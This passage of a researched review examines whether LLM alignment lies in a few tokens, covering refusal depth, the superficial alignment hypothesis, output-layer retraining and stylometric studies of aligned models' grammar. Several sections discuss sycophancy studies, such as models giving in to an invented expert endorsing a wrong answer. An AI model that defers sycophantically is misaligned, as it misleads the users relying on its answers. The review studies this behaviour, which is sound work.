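δ(t) = log [P_before(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁) / P_after(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁)]

The mean suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 under standard DPO to 9.0 under the new method. With natural logarithms, a suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less probable, and 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less probable. The average rate of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests fell from 23.5% to 9.9%.

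In this experiment, even the standard method had a considerable effect far beyond the opening, so "a few tokens deep" describes particular models and training methods better than it describes safety training in general. The figure is an average over all tokens in the unsafe answers, including ordinary words, so it shows that the new method made the whole continuation much less likely, but not which words mattered. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models trained to refuse even partway through an answer still did so less often the further the answer had gone, although signs that the text was harmful remained detectable in their activations.

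A newer design keeps the decision in one place but moves it away from the opening apology. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the request, then a decision token that determines whether it helps. The divergence between the trained and untrained models spreads over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. So how concentrated a behaviour is depends partly on what developers build. Refusing harmful requests can involve an opening phrase, a short passage of reasoning or pressure throughout the answer.

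"A few tokens" can also mean a few words of the vocabulary, used throughout an answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared an aligned Qwen model with its base model on answers to harmful requests and identified the tokens whose probability had risen most, on average, after alignment. The top ten included "I", "'m", "or", "can", "cannot", "but" and the comma. Greatly increasing the base model's preference for the top 50 tokens at every step reduced harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. When random tokens were boosted instead, the rate was 35.0%.

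Fifty tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary, but words like "I" and "but" can occur anywhere, so changing them can affect any part of the answer. The intervention was also strong, because the researchers added 5 to each token's raw score, which multiplies its odds against the untouched tokens by about 148. The fall to 0.5% does not show that the model gave proper refusals, since an incoherent answer would presumably also count as harmless. Still, the list is a reminder that function words can be part of a behaviour that people usually associate with a few stock phrases.

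### Tokens that steer and tokens that carry

A token can express a property of an answer, as "probably" expresses a hedge, or it can steer the rest of the answer towards that property without expressing it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that replacing a single token with a likely alternative can significantly change the outcome of an answer. For example, choosing "hotel" over "spaceship" can change the course of the rest of a story. The paper expects such forks to be exceptions, and most of the likely alternatives to change only the surface of the text.

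Editing the same token at two different times can show whether it carries a property, such as hedging, or steers the rest of the answer towards it. One edit changes the token in the finished answer and leaves every other word alone. If this removes the property, the token carried it. The other edit changes the token while the answer is still unfinished and lets the model write the rest. If only this edit removes the property, the token steered the later text towards it.

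| Token | Edit, then let the model continue | Edit only the finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| "probably" in a claim about goldfish memory | The rest may stay the same | The hedge disappears |
| "Yes" at the start of an answer endorsing a bad plan | The model may list the plan's faults | The list of advantages remains, so the answer still endorses the plan |
| "Give" at the start of goldfish advice that omits a correction | The model may begin with the correction | The correction is still missing |
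| "the" in a mathematical solution | The model may reach a different result | The result stays the same |

Some tokens both express a behaviour and affect the text that follows. "I cannot" is already a refusal, and it makes further refusal the natural continuation. "Great question!" is praise, and it may make further friendliness more likely.

Cross-sampling and Nudging make only the first kind of edit. They can show that a token choice causes a behaviour, but the cause may be a word that no reader would associate with it. This limits how a developer could use the results. Removing "probably" from training examples might directly reduce a model's use of that hedge, but it would make no sense to remove "the" from mathematical solutions, even if a particular "the" sometimes changes the result.

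### What carries over to hedging, sycophancy and tone

No published study appears to have run a cross-sampling test that measured sycophancy, hedging or tone. A few experiments are similar, but each lacks an essential part of the test.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest example for style, a system for open-ended writing. It switches between a base model and an aligned one within a single answer, using the base model for variety and the aligned model for quality. The best version used the aligned model for punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, it used the base model where the base model was unsure, the opposite of what Nudging does. On one set of prompts, human judges rated the quality of the mixed answers 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the aligned model alone.

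Another version left function words to the aligned model, on the theory that this would keep the style coherent. It scored 0.401 on a combined measure of quality and variety, compared with 0.451 for random switching. The researchers argue that much of the variety from random switching is superficial, but the result is still no evidence that an aligned model's quality lies in its function words. It also doesn't settle whether the model's tone lies in them, because nobody rated the answers for warmth, formality or deference.

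*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a base model, its SFT version and a further aligned version take turns writing passages of 50 tokens. A small model trained for the purpose chose which one wrote next. On a sycophancy benchmark, the three models scored 12.8, 13.0 and 16.4 on their own, and two versions of the switching system scored 16.8 and 17.4. Higher scores are apparently better, and if so, switching produced a slight improvement. But the result can't be traced to particular words, because each passage was a sentence or two long and the aligned model always wrote the first and last ones.

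Other work on sycophancy examines tokens but doesn't test this kind of swap. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions after an invented expert had endorsed a wrong option. Each prompt ended with "My answer is", so the model only had to supply a letter. They estimated how much each word of the prompt had influenced that letter. When models gave in to the expert, the text about the expert had a larger share of the influence in 29 of 30 set-ups. This helps explain what triggers agreement, but it can't show how sycophancy is distributed over an answer, because each answer was only one token.

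*TD-DPO* (2026) describes training on pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies in conversations about autism support. The replies are short, and those in a pair often differ by only a few tokens, to which the method gives special weight. These pairs show that a few words can be enough to make a reply sycophantic. However, they are not a random sample of sycophantic answers, and pairs this similar are very unlikely to include an answer that spends three paragraphs developing a user's bad idea.

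The results for mathematics may not apply well to a model's manner. A solution to a competition problem is right or wrong, and one bad step can spoil it, so small changes in direction have a large effect on accuracy. Refusal is also fairly easy to classify, but tone is a matter of degree and builds up over many sentences. Removing "Great question!" from an answer may make it only slightly less warm.

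The training also differs. Assistants usually acquire much of their manner through SFT and RLHF, while the sparse changes in *Sparse but Critical* came from rewards for correct answers (RLVR). In that paper, SFT changed many more token positions than RLVR did. A similar difference may exist inside models. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked activation patterns associated with sycophancy during training. SFT altered the patterns substantially, while reward-based training mostly kept them and changed how much the model used them. The study did not connect these patterns to individual words in an answer, so it supports caution about applying the RLVR result to SFT but can't be used to estimate how many tokens matter.

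Because of its threshold, cross-sampling swaps tokens only where the models differ a lot, so it never directly introduces a slight preference for certain function words. The method is still informative for mathematics, because if a few swaps recover the full accuracy, the many small differences were not needed for it. For tone, those small differences could be part of what the researcher wants to measure. They might still appear indirectly, since a base model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, and a few swapped words at the start could lead it to write like an assistant for the rest of the answer.

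An experiment could separate these possibilities by recording which model supplied each word. Suppose a base model's answers contain two hedges on average and the aligned model's contain ten, and that 20 swaps bring the mixed answers up to ten. If eight of those ten hedges are swapped tokens, the swaps mostly inserted the hedging directly. If the base model wrote nine of them, the swaps led it to hedge more in its own text. Comparing the function words in the text the base model wrote would similarly show whether the less visible part of the style had also changed.

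## Is superficial alignment the same as alignment in a few tokens?

Lin and colleagues presented their low counts of shifted tokens as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge before alignment and that alignment mainly teaches it a format and style. Researchers have since tested the hypothesis in several other ways. Most of these tests did not measure where in an answer the changes fall, so they don't show whether alignment is concentrated in a few tokens.

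### Two tests from 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", while its knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. They reasoned that, if so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

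"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a base model with 65 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 examples using SFT and no RLHF. The researchers took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They kept the questions varied and the style of the answers uniform. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that used "I" or "my", and they began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question. On 300 test prompts, human judges found the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

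Lin and colleagues then tried URIAL, a method that leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. It places a system prompt and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's question. The system prompt specifies well-structured answers with "an engaging tone". The example answers open warmly, use numbered lists where they suit the question, and close with a summary.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With only a template around the question, the Llama-2-7B base model averaged 2.90. Adding examples with plain answers raised this to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Llama-2-chat. With URIAL, the Mistral base model scored 4.63, higher than the trained Mistral-Instruct at 4.44. Lin and colleagues cautioned that coding and mathematics might still require training.

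### Four claims with one name

People call alignment superficial because it needs few examples, can work by changing few parameters, can be replaced by a short prompt, or changes few tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) groups earlier arguments for the hypothesis under examples, parameters and prompts. Training on a few examples, changing a few parameters or adding a short prompt can each affect words throughout an answer.

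An instruction of a few words can affect every sentence of an answer. For example, IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, includes rules such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas. A model can draw on its prompt whenever it chooses a token, so the 1,011 tokens of the URIAL prompt may influence any word of the answer.

A small number of examples can also contain a lot of text. The 1,000 examples in *LIMA* contain about 750,000 tokens, most of them in the answers, and SFT trains the model to predict the answers token by token. This gives the model plenty of evidence of how often the writers used "the" or "but". Leaving out first-person answers could also make a model less likely to write "I" wherever the word could appear, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

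Changing a single parameter can affect a whole text. For example, adding 0.25 to the raw score of "the" at every position would make the word slightly more likely throughout the text.

Alignment that changes only a few tokens is also not necessarily superficial, because the choice of those tokens can depend on a lot of learned information. Cross-sampling swapped few tokens but needed the whole trained model to choose them.

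### Retraining only the output layer

"Superficial" can also be defined by depth inside the network. A stack of transformer layers processes the text so far, relating its words to one another, and produces a list of numbers for the current position. The output layer, a single table of numbers, then converts that list into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities.

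Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of alignment a base model could acquire through its output layer alone. They froze the transformer layers, so the model processed text exactly as before, and added a trainable adjustment to the output layer:

scoresₜ = (W + ΔW) f(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the text up to position t, f stands for the frozen transformer layers, W is the original output layer and ΔW is the adjustment. Chen and colleagues gave the same text to this model and to the aligned model, then trained ΔW to bring their predictions together by minimizing

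L = Σₜ KL(Pₜ(aligned) ‖ Pₜ(adjusted base))

The training target was the aligned model's own probabilities. The aim was to extract what alignment had already taught that model, without adding facts from new data.

They trained the adjustment on about 3,000 questions from four benchmarks and tested it on other questions from the same four. GSM8K contains school math problems, Toxigen tests for toxic language, AdvBench contains harmful requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The table counts an answer as harmful only if it received the worst possible harm rating.

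| Model | Correct on GSM8K | Toxicity score | Harmful answers on AdvBench | Truthful and informative on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B base, new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B base, new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
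| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the gains in safety and toxicity. On average, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. The smaller model recovered 94% of its TruthfulQA gain and the larger one 67%, but some of that difference may be chance because there were only 100 test questions. The method recovered less of the mathematics gain in other model families, about a quarter for Mistral and 38% for Qwen.

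Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial. In one of their examples, a problem asks for the total cost of some pastries. The base model with the new output layer set out the steps in an orderly way, as the aligned model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The aligned model gave the correct total, $694. When they gave the base model the aligned model's text up to the total, its top prediction for the first digit was 8, while the aligned model's was 6.

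The missing ability required changes deeper in the network, yet in the answer it showed up at one digit. The opposite combination is also possible. The output layer is the shallowest part of the network to retrain, but the model uses it for every token it writes. At position t, the adjustment changes the score of a token v by

Δscoreₜ(v) = ΔWᵥ · f(xₜ)

where ΔWᵥ is the row of the adjustment that belongs to v. That row is the same at every position, while f(xₜ) varies with the text. The adjustment could therefore raise "To" sharply at the start of an answer and also make "of" slightly more likely throughout. In the pastry example, it changed the model's first choice to "To" at the opening, but also to "of", "at" and "she" at other positions. So a change can be shallow in the network and spread across the text.

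The largest differences between the original base model and the aligned model were still within roughly the first ten tokens of answers. The new output layer removed nearly all the difference there and less of it later. This fits the finding that refusals depend heavily on their opening words, and it may help explain why the safety gains were so easy to recover. Once the new output layer produces the beginning of a refusal, the frozen layers can continue it.

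The experiment also suggests that training on few examples and using a short prompt are not interchangeable. When Chen and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7B base model on the *LIMA* examples, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 66% to 84%. When they gave the base model the URIAL prompt instead, the share fell to 7%. Only 13 of the *LIMA* examples deal with harmful or toxic requests, whereas one of the three examples in the URIAL prompt shows the model declining such a request.

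*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work that identifies a model's final layers as critical for following instructions. These layers come last in the computation for each token, so they run throughout an answer, including at its first word.

A small change in output probabilities also does not always mean that little has changed inside the model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) studied models that had lost an aligned behaviour through later training. When trained on the alignment data again, these models recovered the behaviour faster than they had first learned it, in tests of both safety and sentiment. The earlier alignment had left a lasting change that was not visible in the models' behaviour, and a comparison of token probabilities could miss it.

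### Measuring the change in bits

Examples, parameters and prompts are hard to compare directly, because there is no obvious way to say whether 1,000 examples are more or less than a million changed parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to make a model good at a task. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ, given a model θ, as

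C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, is at least δ }

In words, it is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it can use the model. A task may be very complex for a program that starts from nothing but simple for one that can use a pretrained model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many difficult and useful tasks are of this kind.

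Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. The length of any such program is an upper bound on the true complexity. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and code to train the model on them, and others contained additional parameters. Each program's length included the Python script and its data but not standard software libraries or the model itself.

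Very short programs greatly improved the pretrained models' accuracy on GSM8K. Without a program, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. This ability came from the earlier training, not from the programs. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the best program reached 67.6% with the pretrained version but only 1.1% with a version whose parameters were random.

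The method also measures what further training adds. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics. After the developers trained it as an assistant, it needed hardly any additional instruction to score highly, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference. Assistant training also raised the best achievable score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Part of these effects may come from overlap, since both models' assistant training included material related to the GSM8K problems.

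A program's length in bits measures how much information is needed to change a model's behaviour, not where in the text the change appears. A program that makes a model write only in lowercase could be very short and still affect every sentence. The 151-kilobyte result therefore supports the superficial alignment hypothesis in one sense, but not the claim that alignment is confined to a few tokens.

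### What the critics dispute

Critics object mainly to the idea that alignment teaches only style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that require several steps. If a few examples were enough to bring out everything a model could do, the scores should have levelled off early. Instead, they followed a power law:

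P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to the data. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6.

GPT-4o then classified the models' wrong answers. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining with more examples. This supports the hypothesis for format but not for reasoning.

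Raghavendra and colleagues also cast doubt on the kind of evidence used in *LIMA*. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The *LIMA* model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the *LIMA* model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's only 0.24% of the time. A judge can evidently favor chatbot style and overlook wrong answers, so tests based on preferences may make a change of style look like most of what alignment requires.

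A final experiment used news events from after the model's original training. Training on multi-step questions that contained no recent news made the model better at using new facts. With the relevant event in the prompt, it answered 71% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 34% for the base model.

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert agrees that later training mostly draws out behaviours already latent in the base model. But he rejects the word "superficial", because reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to write out long reasoning and so score much higher on difficult tests. In his view, a model can get an ability from its original training and still need substantial further training to use it reliably.

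Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the critics read too much into the hypothesis. A model can have knowledge relevant to a task and still need more than a few examples to reach its best possible score, which is why their definition includes the target score δ. A few hundred bytes may be enough for 72% in mathematics, while a score close to 100% may need far more information, so the power law and the short programs are compatible.

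The reply resolves much of the dispute, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for alignment to count as superficial. Without these thresholds, a critic who finds that more training helps has shown only that a higher score requires a longer program.

They also question the output-layer test. In their experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, retraining only that layer produced neither short programs nor high scores. In Llama-2-7B, the layer is a table of about 131 million numbers, so a change confined to it still takes many bits to describe. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what one layer can learn. That is a fair objection to the label, but the output-layer test still shows what a base model can do without any change to the way it processes text.

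### How close the tests come to tone and sycophancy

None of these studies measured sycophancy or tone directly. TruthfulQA tests models on popular misconceptions, but a good score doesn't rule out sycophancy. A model could correctly answer a question about how long goldfish remember things and still fail to correct a user who, while asking about tanks, mentions the myth that goldfish have very short memories.

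The "style" that levelled off after 100 examples was a layout rather than a tone. The models had to write a chain of smaller questions with answers, then a separator, then the final result. We can infer little from how quickly they learned this about how quickly a model learns to be warm or to qualify its claims.

The closest measure of tone is the engagement score that GPT-4 gave in the URIAL study. Llama-2-7B scored 3.09 with the bare template, 4.65 with URIAL and 4.70 after SFT and RLHF. This is good evidence that the base model could already write engagingly and needed only a prompt to do so. But the prompt asked for an engaging tone and demonstrated greetings, expressions of sympathy, lists and friendly closings together, so we can't tell from the score whether GPT-4 was responding to a "Hello!" at the start or to the wording of the whole answer.

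Task complexity could apply to tone, because its definition works with any score. A researcher could have people rate answers for warmth, then look for the shortest program that brings a base model to a given rating. To locate the warmth, the researcher would also have to edit the model's answers, for example by deleting the greetings and closings, and have people rate them again.

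## How much of an aligned model's style lies in function words and grammar?

Stylometrists, who study writing style statistically, can examine the wording of whole answers, not just greetings and other stock phrases. They count words and constructions across many texts, so they can detect preferences too slight to notice in a single answer. They have found that aligned models differ from people, from base models and from one another in function words and grammar. But models also have recognizable openings, layouts and content, and all these features overlap so much that the studies can't determine exactly how much of a model's style lies in function words and grammar.

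### Why ordinary words identify authors

The best-known case concerns the *Federalist* papers, 77 essays supporting the US Constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. Sentence length couldn't settle the question, since Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) instead used function words such as "by" and "to", which are frequent enough to count reliably and occur at fairly stable rates whatever the topic. A word like "war" is less useful because it is common in an essay on the armed forces and rare in one on voting, whoever wrote it.

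The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. If its occurrences follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, about 0.25% (e⁻⁶) of Hamilton's 2,000-word essays would lack "upon", compared with about 72% of Madison's. Most words separate the two men less clearly. For example, Madison tended to use "by" more and Hamilton "to" more, but their ranges overlapped. Mosteller and Wallace therefore combined the evidence from many words and concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers.

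A simpler way to combine words is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. It is still among the most widely used measures of style, according to *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026). Hoover, in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, explains the calculation. It uses the most frequent words in a collection, 150 in Burrows's own example. For each word w, it expresses the frequency f in a text T as a number of standard deviations σ from the collection's average μ, and then compares the text with the work of a candidate author A:

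z_w(T) = (f_w(T) − μ_w) / σ_w

Delta(T, A) = (1/n) Σ_w |z_w(T) − z_w(A)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. Dividing by σ gives each of the n words equal weight, although "the" is far more common than most of the others. Burrows tried the method on 32 long poems, half of them by poets who were not among the candidates, and got 30 right. In Hoover's tests on American novels, the best versions matched 19 of 20 to the correct author. Burrows found that accuracy fell when he cut the list from 150 words to 40, so even fairly minor words helped.

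*Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026) gives the usual explanation for such results, that frequent words carry little meaning and authors use them unconsciously. This is plausible, but researchers have relied on it more than tested it. Kestemont (2014) complained in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution* that the field is not good at explaining its methods.

Function words also don't contain all of an author's style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, each on the books of one of eight classic authors. They then tested which model best predicted a book that none of them had been trained on. With intact text, it was always the right author's model. When the researchers replaced every content word with a placeholder, the models reliably identified only five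 of the eight authors. They identified six when the function words were replaced instead, and three when only parts of speech were left. The difference between function words and content words was not statistically significant, and both evidently carry some of an author's style.

### Telling chatbots apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize which AI model had written a text. They gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. They repeated the test on four smaller aligned models and on the base models these were made from.

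Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version to find out which features identified the models.

| What the classifier received | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four small aligned models (chance 25%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
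| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Shuffling the words destroys sentence structure and the order of the points, yet the classifier still identified the chat models 88.9% of the time. Most of the information needed to recognize them must therefore also be available from how often each word occurs. The models may still order their words differently, since those differences could duplicate the information in the word frequencies. Shuffling letters reduced accuracy far more. The models used individual letters at almost identical rates, so the classifier had evidently relied on words.

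A shuffled answer still contains its content words, so the test does not isolate the effect of function words. Sun and colleagues did find that Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other chat models. Their examples suggest that layout is part of the reason. In a recipe, ChatGPT listed packages "of" orange-flavored Jello, while Claude wrote "2 boxes orange-flavored Jello". A model that writes in terse lists will use fewer articles and prepositions even if its full sentences are ordinary.

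Headings and bullet points are a strong clue for the classifier, but it doesn't need them. Formatting alone gave 73.1% accuracy, yet removing both formatting and punctuation lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. When Sun and colleagues asked the small aligned models to answer in plain text, the classifier still reached 91.4%.

The opening is another such clue, since the classifier identified the chat models and the small aligned models about half the time from the first token alone. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly", for example. This fits with what Lin and colleagues found, that aligned models diverge most from base models at the start of an answer. But accuracy kept rising as the classifier received more text and levelled off only at about 256 tokens, so the later text adds a good deal of information.

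The rewriting tests limit how much English function words can explain. Chinese has no equivalent of "the", yet answers translated into Chinese were almost as easy to identify as the originals. Sun and colleagues attribute this to meaning, such as how much detail a model gives. But a paraphrase or translation can also preserve the layout and the order of the points, so these two tests do not isolate content. A one-paragraph summary removes much of that structure, so the 58.1% accuracy on summaries is better evidence that the models' answers differ in content.

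A classifier can identify a model with 88.9% accuracy from unordered words and 73.1% accuracy from formatting. These figures add up to well over 100% because either kind of evidence can be enough without the other, so they are not shares of a model's style. A classifier with 10,000 examples per model can also use differences that readers would never notice.

Two further experiments show that SFT easily passes on the style of the training answers and leaves little of the base model's own. Sun and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, with 50% expected by chance. Next, they trained one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from the aligned Llama model and another on answers from the aligned Gemma model. The classifier distinguished these copies with 98.9% accuracy.

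### Function words on their own

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) test function words more directly in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*. They compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with 200 texts on the same topics by ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot, 100 from each of two sets of prompts. They ran a principal component analysis on only the 27 most frequent words, all of them function words. This technique finds the combinations of word frequencies that vary most across a collection, without using information about who wrote which text.

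The main combination largely separated human texts from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT generally used fewer function words, except "and", and varied less between types of text. Human essays and Wikipedia entries had clearly different profiles, while ChatGPT's were indistinguishable on the main combination under one set of prompts. A second set of prompts produced more variation, though still less than in the human texts.

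A shortage of function words is often a by-product of grammar. Compare two ways of giving the goldfish advice:

- Goldfish can remember things for months, so they need a tank that they can explore.
- Goldfish retain memories for months, making exploration and environmental complexity important.

Eight of the 15 words in the first version are function words ("can", "for", "so", "they", "a", "that", "they" and "can"). The second version has two among its 11 words, "for" and "and". Nouns such as "exploration" have replaced clauses that needed a subject and a connecting word. Dentella and colleagues found the same pattern in ChatGPT's texts, which had more nouns, more adjectives before nouns, and more phrases joined by "and".

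### Grammar before and after alignment

Dentella and colleagues had no base model to compare, so they couldn't tell whether alignment was responsible. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) could tell, at least for Meta's Llama 3. They collected thousands of human texts, ranging from academic articles to television scripts, and gave roughly the first 500 words of each to six models. They asked each model to write 500 more words in the same style, then compared the result with the human author's own next 500. To make the comparison, they counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had developed to describe varieties of English.

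The four aligned models used present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often as humans did, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often. The table gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was among the models furthest from human usage.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "..., making a large tank worthwhile" | 5.3 times |
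| "That" clause as subject | "That goldfish forget quickly is a myth" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization | "exploration", from "explore" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "active and curious" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The fish was fed" | About half |

The Llama base models used these features at rates much closer to those of human writers. A classifier that added up the evidence from each feature could distinguish their text from human text only about 75% of the time, while classifiers for the aligned models typically reached 93% to 98%. The large and small versions of each model used the features at similar rates. Since the base and aligned versions of Llama share their original training, Reinhart and colleagues concluded that the further training had introduced the noun-heavy style.

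An annotator could easily highlight a participial clause, but would usually have no reason to object to it. GPT-4o's sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" contains two such clauses and would not seem out of place in many human stories. The frequency of these clauses marks the style, and a reader can judge that only over a longer text.

Reinhart and colleagues also found that some of the style lies in individual words, which are easy to identify. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. A developer could discourage these words one by one, but the participial clauses would remain.

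Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, confirmed the advantage of base models in a similar test of 16 models. They combined Biber's features into six broader scales, such as one from involved (as in conversation) to informational. Human writing also shifts along these scales within a text, so they used the change between the first and second parts of each human text as a baseline. The largest Llama 3.1 base model stayed closest to the original style, with an average shift comparable to that baseline. Most models shifted towards informational prose that states explicitly what it refers to.

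These results did not differ systematically between always choosing the most probable token and sampling randomly. The grammatical shift therefore can't consist only of small changes in probability that leave the most probable token the same.

Both studies asked models to continue a text, which is what base models learn to do and may give them an advantage. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, instead gave models a description of a situation, such as a conversation between particular people or an article on a given subject. They tested seven aligned models on conversation, academic writing, instructions, fiction and news. In every case, the model's texts differed more from the human texts than two samples of human texts differed from each other. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. All the models overused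 participial clauses and nominalizations, except the Qwen models in fiction. The noun-heavy style therefore doesn't come only from the continuation task, but the study included no base models, so it can't show that alignment caused the style.

### Fewer constructions and longer sentences

A style can also consist of a narrower range of constructions. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* headlines and analysed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English. They measured diversity with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for species:

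H′ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of constructions that are of type i. For a writer who used only two constructions, the index would be 0.69 if both were equally common and 0.33 if one made up 90% of the total.

Human journalists had the most diverse syntax, followed by base models from 2023 and then by newer aligned models. The differences were especially clear in sentence length.

| Writer | Average sentence length | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
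|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 and 2025 | 22 tokens | 32–33% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18–19 tokens | 35–39% |
| Newer aligned models | 26–30 tokens | 1–4% |

Nearly a third of the journalists' sentences were short, while the aligned models wrote almost no short sentences. This is an especially strong case of a difference spread across the text, because no single word or sentence shows it. Each long sentence may be acceptable on its own, but the text lacks occasional short ones.

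The words that most distinguished the older models included "I", "you" and "we". Alignment may not fully explain any of these differences, though, because Gude and colleagues compared different models from different years, and only the newer ones were told to write as a professional journalist and produce a paragraph of several sentences.

### What models remove when they edit

When a model edits someone's text, the result can be compared directly with the original. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

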